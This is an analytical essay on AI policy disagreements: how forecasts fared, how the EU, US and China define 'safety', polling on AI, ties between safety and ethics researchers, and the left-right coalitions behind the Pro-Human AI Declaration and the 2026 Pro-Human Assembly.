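Another shared forecast has done badly. The five writers thought that in early 2029 the world would probably look much as it did in 2025, and that AI would not be able to discover new science independently. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. Anthropic followed in July with two results in cryptanalysis, the study of breaking codes, and OpenAI with ten more mathematical results in August. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), which lists these results, still judged AI nowhere near as capable as experienced mathematicians, and mentioned an attempt by Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. By the end of November, a proof of the hypothesis had been found with AI.

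On an ordinary reading of the forecast, AI did within a year what the writers had thought it would probably still be unable to do in 2029. One can still defend the forecast by arguing that mathematics isn't an experimental science, or that people chose the problems, but that requires a narrow reading.

The two sides have also moved apart. Kokotajlo and his colleagues track a milestone they call the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved both dates slightly earlier again. Narayanan told his audience in July that his framework was correct "unless and until"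 some break with the past occurred, perhaps because AI began to improve itself. He doubted that AI was close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. He allowed for a few counterexamples in narrow domains, but the Riemann hypothesis is hard to describe as narrow.

The policy points have held up better because they depended little on the forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that common ground in policy mattered more than agreement in beliefs. If AI progresses faster than expected, governments have more reason to want audits and expert staff. The point about the spread of AI through the economy is more vulnerable to faster progress, which leaves people less time to find out which systems they can trust.

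Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have since asked for more. They published a plan called *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and then *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American regulation. The joint essay doesn't discuss controlling the pace of development. A government that wanted to control it would first need to know what the companies were doing, so Kokotajlo's side could treat the shared points as a first step, while the other side could find them roughly sufficient. Both sides agree that audits are beneficial, but the essay doesn't say what should happen if an independent auditor finds that a model is dangerous. The two sides' different expectations would matter a great deal in that decision.

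### What governments mean by "safety"

The five writers defined strong AGI before they discussed it, but governments often sign statements about "safe" AI without defining "safe". In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) examined what the word means in official texts from the European Union, the United States and China. The texts date from 2023 to 2025 and include the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

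They moved a 15-word window through each text, one word at a time, and counted which terms appeared in it together. They then gave each pair of terms a score, where 0 means the two appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 means they never appear apart. Finally, they drew a network for each government, with terms as points and the stronger associations as links.

| | Terms most closely tied to "safety" | Term with the most links | How Guo and Zhang think the government treats AI |
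|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | High risk | As a product to certify |
| United States | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Risk | As a system to optimise |
| China | Stability (0.24), testing (0.23) | *Anquan* (safety or security) | As infrastructure to keep stable |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. They call this "structural incommensurability", and argue that cooperation fails because the governments have no shared object to regulate, rather than because their values differ. If they are right, the US and China could disagree about what counts as an incident when they use the channel for AI incidents they announced in September 2026. Chinese officials might report a chatbot that spread a rumour and caused unrest, while American officials might report only system breakdowns.

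The European result looks solid, because "health" and "safety" appear together in 715 windows. The American result is much weaker, because the US texts contain "safety" only 26 times, and "robustness" and "reliability" fall in only 15 windows each. A moving window of 15 words passes over a single word 15 times, so "robustness" and "reliability" each seem to occur only once in the American collection. The finding that Americans treat safety as an engineering property may depend on one or two sentences.

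The scoring also favours rare words. "Harm" appears with "safety" in 147 windows of the American texts, about ten times as many as "robustness" does, but it scores only 0.18 because the word is also common elsewhere. "Right" has more links in the American network than in the European one, which fits poorly with the idea that Europe, rather than America, builds its rules around rights. Some of the contrast with China comes from language, since *anquan* means both safety and security. The American collection is also partly out of date, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

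Even a much larger collection could not prove the main claim. The words near a term show what officials were writing about, but not what inspectors do, and Guo and Zhang accept that enforcement may differ from the texts. Two regulators could describe their purposes in different words and still require the same test. Sam Daws, an adviser to an AI governance programme at Oxford, thinks something like this is happening. The World Internet Conference (2026), an international organisation based in Beijing, quoted him as saying that European, American and Chinese legislation was highly similar on testing, safe deployment and monitoring. The remark was brief and came without a comparison of the laws, but it concerns what they require rather than how they are worded.

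### A claimed consensus on values

The same organisation, the World Internet Conference, has claimed a deeper agreement. Its *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls a "People-Centered and AI for Good" approach the foundation for global consensus. China Daily (2025) reported that the document was released at a summit in Wuzhen on 8 November that year. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also co-wrote the paper on cross-cultural cooperation that relied on Taylor.

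They give three reasons. Most governments owe their legitimacy partly to protecting human dignity, well-being and safety. The risks of AI cross borders, so no country can deal with them alone. And governments have already adopted common texts, such as UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. Only the first reason is about values, and it concerns what governments need to claim as much as what they believe. The second is a shared interest, which the United States and the Soviet Union also had, and the third shows that governments can agree on wording.

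The framework also criticises export controls and "small cliques" of countries that write rules for themselves, and it calls for a central role for the United Nations. An American official could agree that AI should serve people and still reject all of that. This is Taylor's difficulty again, because the shared phrase comes with one side's view of world politics.

In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) studied what such phrases mean in practice. They interviewed 14 experts from ten countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, Jamaica and New Zealand, and asked them to define five common values of AI ethics in their own cultural context. Several said privacy belongs to a family or community, and one pointed out that privacy laws recognise only the individual. Fairness often meant access, since a service isn't fair if people lack the electricity or internet connection to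 use it. Transparency meant being able to trust and question a system. One expert described farmers who became uneasy about sharing their data because nobody could explain how an AI tool knew that it would rain.

The sample is small. The researchers approached 62 people and 14 took part, none of them from China. Asking people to define a value "based on your cultural context" also encourages them to look for differences. Still, the examples are specific enough to help someone draft a rule. A law that lets each person consent to the use of their own data would satisfy one idea of privacy but leave a family with no say over information that exposes all its members.

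Guo and Zhang disagree with the World Internet Conference about how much governments already share, but the two propose similar remedies. Guo and Zhang want ways of translating between regulatory systems, and the conference's Wuzhen framework recommends that countries translate and adapt one another's standards and recognise the results. Officials could start on that work without deciding who is right about values.

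### What the public agrees on

Surveys suggest a great deal of agreement among voters in the United States. In February, 1,004 likely voters chose between pairs of statements for the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). Eighty per cent preferred an approach in which people stay in charge of AI and companies answer for harm, while 10 per cent preferred fast progress with light rules. Eighty-nine per cent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 73 per cent of Donald Trump's chose the first option. Of all respondents, 69 per cent agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and 9 per cent disagreed.

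The institute campaigns for such limits and was testing the principles of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which it supports. Its preferred option also combined several popular goals, including privacy and the protection of children. A voter who wanted both strict protection for children and rapid progress in medicine had to choose one package or the other. The margin of error, 4.7 percentage points, doesn't cover such effects. The result is good evidence that few Americans want AI companies left alone, but weaker evidence that 80 per cent would support a particular bill once its opponents had explained its drawbacks.

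Surveys with identical wording can also get very different answers. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that used the sentence word for word. Seventy per cent of American voters agreed with it in a July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The groups and dates differ, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap.

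John P. Nelson's essay *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, spring 2026) uses the same sentence as an example of agreement on very mild terms and asks, "Who could disagree with that?" On those figures, three in ten voters and most of the undergraduates did not agree. But Nelson's main complaint is that the statement gives no guidance on what to do, and he thinks the usual principles of AI ethics, such as fairness, have the same fault.

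Nelson proposed building instead on "public values", the policy scholar Barry Bozeman's term for goals that almost everyone in a political community endorses, even if they disagree about how to reach them. In Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 Americans, over 90 per cent supported values including freedom of speech, gender equality and physical safety, and over 80 per cent supported privacy and access to health care. Nelson points out that the agencies that regulate drugs, pollution and road safety grew out of widespread dismay at quack medicines, dirty air and traffic deaths. He would use a list of public values to assess how AI is affecting society, and have citizens discuss the hard cases in organised forums.

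Public values are arguably as abstract as the principles Nelson criticises. Nearly all Americans support both free speech and safety, but they disagree about whether a chatbot should answer a question about explosives. Nelson accepts that people differ over such cases, and expects them to find agreement through discussion, political bargaining and experiments in individual states. So the list is mainly a starting point. Its advantage over a list of AI principles is that Americans already have laws, courts and long experience of arguing about these values. But public values belong to a particular community, so an American list would not help much in a negotiation with the Chinese government.

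### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

Specialists often agree with one another on technical priorities more than members of the public do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a successor to the 2025 document, records that its contributors largely agreed, with some disagreements. But people who join a consensus project probably expect to agree. The contributors acknowledge that better tools for managing risk do little by themselves to distribute the benefits of AI fairly or to check the power of those who control it.

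Those two subjects are central to AI ethics, the study of present harms, while AI safety has concentrated on catastrophe. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often the two communities work together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 relevant papers from 12 major conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified each paper and author by the share of safety and ethics terms, and mapped who had written with whom.

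Roytburg and Miller found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community, and that 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two communities. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one community rose to about 90 per cent. A coalition that wanted both communities would depend on a few people who know both, and could lose much of the connection if those people changed jobs.

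However, researchers usually write with people in their own laboratory, so these figures are weak evidence of what they believe. Roytburg and Miller also found that 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so the fields overlap more in subject matter than in co-authorship. They see some common technical ground too, because both fields are trying to make opaque systems easier to understand. Ethics researchers want transparency so that people affected by a decision can challenge it, and safety researchers want to interpret a model's inner workings so that they can detect dangerous behaviour.

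*Mind the Gap!* describes two arguments that divide the communities. Ethics researchers often say that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent from people whom AI is already harming. Researchers on the engineering side complain that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a system. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's classification of how the two groups deal with each other: they confront each other, ignore each other, coexist separately, or try to build bridges. The researchers who proposed incompletely theorized agreements in 2021 hoped for something between the last two. A campaign for one bill may need only coexistence, since each group can write its own letter of support.

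### Which disagreements evidence can settle

The complaint about catastrophes contains a factual claim and a value judgement. Someone could study budgets to find out whether work on future risks takes money from work on present harms. How much a society should spend on people in trouble now, compared with people who might die in a future disaster, is a question about values.

Suppose the nonprofit and the church federation must choose between two projects. One would certainly prevent 60 deaths from AI errors in hospitals. The other would reduce by one in a million the chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million people, which saves 100 lives on average. The nonprofit chooses the second project because 100 is more than 60. The federation may choose the first because the hospital patients are already in danger and somebody is responsible for them. More research won't settle that disagreement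 if both members already accept these estimates.

But suppose new research shows that the second project would reduce the chance by only one in ten million. It would then save ten lives on average, and both members would choose the hospital. Members can't use evidence to settle how to weigh present and future people, but better evidence sometimes lets them agree on a project anyway.

It helps to ask about facts and responsibilities separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks over the next five years, asking how severe each risk was, who was most vulnerable to it and who was responsible for dealing with it. Records of accidents could correct the experts' answers about severity and vulnerability. Responsibility depends partly on facts, such as who can prevent the harm, but also on what people owe one another. The poll question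 about superintelligence mixes facts and obligations in the same way. Two voters who both think the risk of disaster is 5 per cent may disagree about whether developers must prove superintelligence safe or their critics must prove it unsafe.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor, their co-authors on the joint essay, mostly about facts, so evidence ought eventually to bring them together. One obstacle is that they look at different evidence. Kokotajlo and his colleagues watch how much coding AI can take over. Narayanan and Kapoor watch how people use AI at work, which they expect to change slowly even if the technology advances quickly. Narayanan noted in his keynote that the number of human translators had stayed roughly stable, although machine translation came close to human quality almost a decade ago. On this view, a spectacular proof is weak evidence about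 the economy, and he and Kapoor had said in advance that a new breakthrough should not make readers more sceptical of their thesis. They also observed that the two sides disagree about things anyone could measure today, such as how fast people are adopting AI, and that it may be impossible to tell whether a company has built AGI even after it has done so.

The five writers said they were still working together on measures that would show which of the futures they describe was arriving. They need to agree on these measures before the results come in, because otherwise each side could choose the measure that suits it.

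People who disagree about facts also have a reason to support rules that produce evidence, because each side expects the evidence to prove it right. Someone who thinks AI is about to escape control and someone who thinks it is an ordinary technology can both want companies to report incidents, the first expecting alarming reports and the second expecting dull ones. This may be why the writers agreed so easily on transparency, audits and reporting. The union and the company have less to gain from evidence in their dispute over automation, since they could agree on exactly how many jobs a system would replace and still disagree about whether the company should install it.

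## Can left and right campaign together against a common danger?

Five writers with time to revise a text can find out exactly where they agree, but campaigners usually collect signatures first and discover their disagreements later. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has organised most of the US attempts to unite left and right over AI.

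### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, but no leading developer paused. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports that more than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, who later founded his own AI company.

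Some of the best-known critics of AI companies refused to join the call for a pause. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a 2021 paper that compared language models to "stochastic parrots", which string words together without understanding them. The pause letter cited this paper in its first footnote. The four replied that they supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but rejected its account of the danger. They thought talk of "powerful digital minds" was hype that distracted people from harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose how they built their systems and to answer for the results.

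The two sides could probably have agreed on several rules. But the letter also warned of machines that might outnumber and outsmart people, and it was hard to sign it without seeming to accept that warning. FLI's later campaigns asked for more of what critics of present harms wanted. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a prominent sceptic of extinction warnings in 2023, endorsed FLI's declaration three years later.

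### Ninety-nine votes in the Senate

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. No single organisation assembled the opposition. Seventeen Republican governors defended their states' right to legislate, and 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress. The Teamsters union opposed the moratorium, as did parents' groups that wanted to keep state laws protecting children. Steve Bannon campaigned against it on his show. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to save her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices.

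Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main defender in the Senate, offered Blackburn a five-year compromise with exemptions for child safety and for performers. She accepted it on a Sunday, withdrew the next day, and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision. Early on 1 July the Senate agreed, 99 to 1. Cruz voted with the majority once he had lost, so the count overstates how many senators cared about removing the provision.

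The governors and the Teamsters only had to agree that Congress should leave the states alone, even if they disagreed about what any state should do about AI. That is much easier than agreeing on a federal law, which requires a majority to accept the same text.

Cruz's offer also revealed a weakness that others soon tried to exploit. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework that advised Congress to replace conflicting state laws with a single "minimally burdensome" standard. *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) found that some conservative child-safety advocates were ready to bargain. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project said pro-family groups would keep supporting the framework if it included age checks and protection from chatbots. "We just have to make deals," he said. Nathan Leamer, who runs the industry-friendly group Build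 American AI, thought child protections were the only way to win such groups' support for overriding state laws. If these groups accept, the alliance of 2025 will lose some of its most persuasive Republican members.

### One sentence on superintelligence

FLI's next statement was a single sentence. In October 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place until there was broad scientific consensus that developers would do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex among the signatories. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* adds the broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore,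 an early supporter of Donald Trump. (FLI gives money to Transformer's publisher.)

People who never want superintelligence to exist can sign this sentence, and so can people who would welcome it after enough testing. An accompanying poll suggests that both groups are large. Thirty per cent of American adults said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34 per cent would allow it once someone had confirmed that people could control it. The two conditions let these groups campaign together for now, but they do not settle who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, how governments would enforce the ban, or what would happen if China did not join.

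### Thirty-three principles

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came out of several workshops and a meeting in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026. About 90 people attended. In *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, Nguyen (2026) reports that none of them knew who else was coming until they entered the room. The institute's event page lists staff from the conservative Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and Bannon's *War Room*.

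FLI invited nobody from the big AI companies. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen this was deliberate, because companies' size and money tend to make their view dominate any meeting they attend. By contrast, Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had all been supporters at FLI's 2017 conference on AI principles. FLI would have invited the union, the church federation and the nonprofit from the invented coalition, but not the company.

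According to Nguyen, 94 per cent of those present approved even the declaration's least popular position. That is remarkable for such a mixed group, though the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had chosen the guests. Attending was also easier than endorsing the declaration, and neither the Heritage Foundation nor the ACLU is among the supporting organisations FLI lists.

The declaration has 33 principles under five headings. Some are close to being rules, while others state an aim that almost anyone could accept.

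| Heading | Number of principles | A concrete clause | An open clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping Humans in Charge | 7 | Operators must be able to shut down powerful systems promptly | Humans should have "meaningful" control |
| Avoiding Concentration of Power | 6 | No government bailouts for AI corporations | Society should share AI's benefits "broadly" |
| Protecting the Human Experience | 7 | Companies must test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts | AI should not supplant family, friendship or faith communities |
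| Human Agency and Liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI | AI should empower its users rather than "enfeeble" them |
| Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies | 7 | Criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children | AI companies must not have "undue influence" over their rules |

Even the concrete clauses leave a lot for a legislator to decide. A law on off-switches would have to define a powerful system and specify who may order a shutdown. The partners' other political disagreements would also return over the open clauses. The Progressive Democrats of America and a conservative family institute can both endorse "Shared Prosperity" as it stands, but the first might share AI's benefits through taxes and public services, while the second might prefer better wages for parents.

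The principles contain nothing on China, data centres, copyright, racial discrimination or whether federal law should override state law. Joe Allen, a former *War Room* correspondent who attended, told Nguyen that participants quickly agreed that AI alone should not operate lethal weapons. However, the only weapons the final text covers are weapons of mass destruction.

According to the declaration, the signatories agree with the "spirit" of the principles, and FLI alone signed the preamble, which describes a "race to replace" humanity. A church can therefore sign without accepting FLI's reasons, something the critics of 2023 had found difficult to do. But nobody can tell which clauses a given signatory would defend. One supporter, the Project Liberty Institute, endorsed the overall vision but added that some provisions on liability and on keeping the industry competitive "will need elaboration"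 before they become policy.

Supporters have presented the same text to their followers in very different ways. In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies describes Silicon Valley and the federal government as partners in a "transhumanist project" to supplant the family. The global campaigning group Ekō, in its petition *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), asks people to sign because, it says, billionaires are risking everything to get richer. Most of Ekō's supporters would probably not have signed Toscano's version.

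### The Pro-Human Assembly

FLI brought many of the signatories to Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly on 15 September 2026. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports an audience of nearly 300 people, including religious leaders, actors and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. In The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026), two members of Congress from neighbouring Texas districts explain why they came. Greg Casar, a Democrat, wanted to ban systems too powerful for people to control. Chip Roy, a Republican, spoke about the dignity of work and said God had given people dominion over the planet.

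Bernie Sanders warned that AI could escape human control. Steve Bannon spoke directly after him and praised his summary of the risk (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*), but the two men's remedies had little in common.

| Question | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act? | Congress, by passing a law | President Trump, by executive action |
| What should the government do? | Ban superintelligent AI permanently | Test and approve the strongest models before release |
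| What about China? | Negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI | Cut China off from American chips and technology, and remove Chinese nationals from laboratories |

Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies made the demand for testing and approval in a letter to the president earlier in the year, according to F-NEWS's *Bannons KI-Aufstand*. Bannon had also signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, so he and Sanders had both supported a prohibition in writing.

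Bannon preferred executive action because he expected legislation to be complicated and slow. But executive action required Trump, who had called the danger a "hoax" the day before. Sanders's plan needed Trump too, because a president can veto a bill and Congress rarely has the two-thirds majorities to override a veto. Neither Bannon nor Sanders explained how he would change Trump's mind.

Their disagreement over China is harder to resolve. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, took it as a sign of how limited their agreement was. A pause treaty would need mutual inspections, but Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party. Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, reported that Humans First, a conservative group that had endorsed the declaration, published an "America First"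 platform in October with export controls and visa restrictions. Some of its partners on the left would campaign against the visa rules.

### Catastrophe, children and liability

Brad Carson co-founded Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation with money from Anthropic. He told the Hindustan Times that supporters of a federal law might have to compromise on two questions to win votes from both parties. One was how easily the government could shut down a dangerous model. The other was whether a bill should cover only existential risks, such as AI-designed biological weapons, or also liability and children's use of chatbots.

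Broadening a bill can gain or lose votes, depending on what its sponsors add. Suppose, to use invented numbers, 52 of the 100 senators would support a bill on catastrophic risks alone. It would fail, because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Adding rules on children's chatbots would attract another 12, for a total of 64. Adding broad liability for developers as well would drive away nine, leaving 55. A campaigner who wants to prevent catastrophe might therefore take up child safety and resist adding liability, even if she thinks liability is right. The same 12 senators might also vote for an industry bill that protected children and overrode state laws, so campaigners and industry both have a reason to court them.

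Parents and unions have reason to worry about the opposite compromise, a law that covers only biological weapons and runaway AI. If Congress passed one, many legislators would feel that they had dealt with AI, and the parents would have to start again with fewer allies. The declaration avoids this problem by including everyone's demands, but a bill that did the same would face the opponents of every demand.

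Campaigners who want a ban also disagree with those who want oversight. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly. The bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require government testing instead. A supporter of a ban could accept testing as a first step, but a testing regime normally allows models that pass. Someone who believes no current test could detect a dangerous superintelligence would, by backing such a regime, be helping to license one.

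The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI* describes the problem from the right. The writer advocates limited government and has fought Sanders over health care and climate policy. He shares nearly all of Sanders's fears about AI, but he expects to disagree with him about solutions and is reluctant to call for new regulation.

### Can AI companies be allies?

Sanders and Bannon agreed more clearly about who their opponents were than about what they feared. Both attacked the power of tech billionaires, but shortly after Sanders had warned of catastrophe, Bannon told the Assembly, "We're not doomers." A company that lobbies for safety tests could help a coalition against catastrophe, but any AI company would be an awkward partner in a coalition against AI companies.

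The question became pressing a few days before the Assembly, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay promising to rein in the development of the company's most advanced systems and asking for regulation. Altman and Musk quickly endorsed it. Sanders called the companies' pledges a start, but not enough. Bannon accused the companies' leaders of trying to keep the profits while the public carried the risk.

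Neil Chilson, a former official at the Federal Trade Commission, suspected a bid for monopoly. He pointed out that the telephone company AT&T sought regulation in 1913 and then enjoyed decades of government protection. Mark MacCarthy, a specialist in competition policy at Georgetown University, told The National that the comparison with AT&T was not quite accurate, and that he favoured compulsory safety testing. A company can gain from a rule that also protects the public. The provisions it tries to remove can help show whether it is supporting the rule or steering it for its own benefit.

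Much of the distrust concerns effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. Many of them treat AI risk as a priority. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes the movement's links to Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is married to one of the movement's leading figures. The Trump adviser David Sacks says organisations tied to the movement belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes nearly the opposite complaint and wants humanists to lead instead. On the left, The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that the movement's ideas give the very rich a moral excuse for their wealth, though it grants that some members fund worthy projects.

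The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* goes further and alleges a premeditated effort. It traces grants, former jobs and political donations among the people behind a July 2026 open letter, in which 1,300 employees of AI laboratories asked the government to slow automated AI research. These links show that many of the campaigners know and fund one another, but not that the employees were insincere, and any campaign involves coordination. The article also makes at least one mistake, naming Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the leader of FLI, whose president is Anthony Aguirre. Still, a legislator who believes she is hearing from many independent groups should know if they share a donor.

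### What has become law

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law regulating frontier AI, and the main legal results were in the states. In December 2025, three months after California adopted its incident-reporting law, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed one that requires faster disclosure and sets larger fines. According to the Hindustan Times analysis, both laws would have been stronger without opposition from groups such as Leading the Future, a political committee whose supporters include an OpenAI co-founder. Democratic governors signed both laws in states where Democrats control the legislature, so neither law needed an alliance with Bannon's wing of the Republican Party.

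The alliance has had some influence in Republican states. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with FLI on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. His directive put no duty on AI companies. At the federal level, the companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House two weeks after the Assembly.

The elections of 3 November 2026 could change who writes federal bills from January 2027, when the new members of Congress take their seats, but the president who signs them will still be Trump until January 2029. Campaigners turned at once to the choice of committee chairs, because a chair can keep a bill from reaching a vote. More than 50 groups, for example, wrote to the Democratic leaders about the choice.

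Broad support doesn't guarantee a law. In July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but it died in the House. The Business Times' *Why Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon are agreeing on AI* suggests that blurred party lines have slowed AI legislation. This is plausible, since party leaders decide which bills get time for debate, and they prefer those that unite their own members. They may therefore be unwilling to schedule a bill that divides both parties, even if it has many supporters.

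### The case for the alliance and its critics

Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, gave Nguyen the clearest argument for a broad alliance. Her union could have campaigned for child safety alone, but it would have put only limited pressure on legislators, who would be more nervous if other unions, religious groups and some people from the other party made the same demand. The lobbying research on unlikely partners gives her argument some support. Campaigners worried about AI risk also need more supporters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew at most a couple of hundred people, most of them men and nearly all white.

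Some on the left object that right-wing partners gain respectability from a joint campaign and may use it for other causes. In *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026), the World Socialist Web Site accused Sanders and the union leaders of legitimising the "fascist right". It pointed to Amy Kremer, the chair of Humans First, whose earlier group organised the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The site opposes Sanders and the union leadership on almost everything, but less radical people share the worry. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that progressives who planned to join a data centre protest hesitated when they learned that Humans First was a co-host, because they feared that it also stood for white nationalism and attacks on women's rights.

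Weingarten could answer that sharing a platform on AI doesn't commit her to Kremer's other opinions. That answer is convincing for a joint letter about chatbots, but less so if the publicity helps Kremer recruit people who then support her on immigration. The harm falls mainly on immigrants and others who had no say in the alliance, and the organisers seldom consider it when they describe how broad the alliance is.

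Critics on the right think the left is using conservatives. The Dossier called Humans First a front that effective altruists had built to bring progressive regulation to conservatives. Curtis (2026), in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*, repeated a Fox News report about left-wing organisers and a loan from the Center for AI Safety. The origins of Humans First give the charge some basis. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that it launched in a New York church hall in March 2026, and that one of the organisers was a veteran of the Sunrise Movement, an anti-Trump climate group. A month later it became a group for "grassroots conservatives" under Kremer, and the progressive staff left to form their own organisation.

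But the platform Humans First published in October is hard to explain as a progressive project, since few progressive donors would ask for visa restrictions. The founders may have hoped to direct a conservative movement and found that conservatives had their own goals.

The split doesn't prove that mixed groups must fail. Humans in Control (2026), a cross-partisan organisation founded in January 2026, was still recruiting volunteers and raising money in August. But Humans First shows how difficult it is for one organisation to speak to both sides, because a single organisation needs one chair and one position on every question a journalist asks. A looser alliance avoids some of this difficulty. Bannon, Beck, Rice and Moore signed both the 2025 statement and the 2026 declaration without having to join one another's organisations.

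### When an issue becomes partisan

The political scientists Edward Carmines and James Stimson studied how race came to divide the American parties. In the 1950s each party had both supporters and opponents of civil rights, and in 1964 a larger share of Republicans than of Democrats in Congress voted for the Civil Rights Act. That year the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater for president, though he had voted against the act. Party leaders and activists then took clearer sides, and voters gradually noticed and followed. Greg Adams found a similar pattern for abortion, with members of Congress dividing by party first and the public following more slowly, over about two decades.

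Environmental policy had a longer bipartisan period. The Senate passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 with no votes against. As late as 1997, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008, 76 per cent of Democrats and 42 per cent of Republicans said so.

If AI follows this pattern, today's polls are a poor guide to how long the alliance will last. Many of the voters who told FLI's pollsters in February 2026 that people should stay in charge of AI had probably not heard a clear position from their own party. They were starting to hear one by September, when the Democratic leaders in Congress called for urgent action, while the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said that hasty regulation would lose the race to China. Carson predicts that every Democratic presidential candidate in 2028 will support some kind of pause. That would help campaigners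 among Democrats but make it harder for a Republican to support one without seeming to join the other side.

The parties have not yet settled into opposing sides on AI, however. The day after Trump's "hoax" remark, Vice-President J.D. Vance said that companies "building Frankenstein" should stop. Several prominent Democrats, including Obama and Harris, had just endorsed an initiative to repair relations with the technology industry. Some issues never become partisan. In 2016 the Pew Research Center found that Republicans and Democrats had similar views on genetically modified food, perhaps because no party leader had made it a cause. Party leaders are unlikely to leave AI alone, since campaigners are asking them and presidents to take positions on it.

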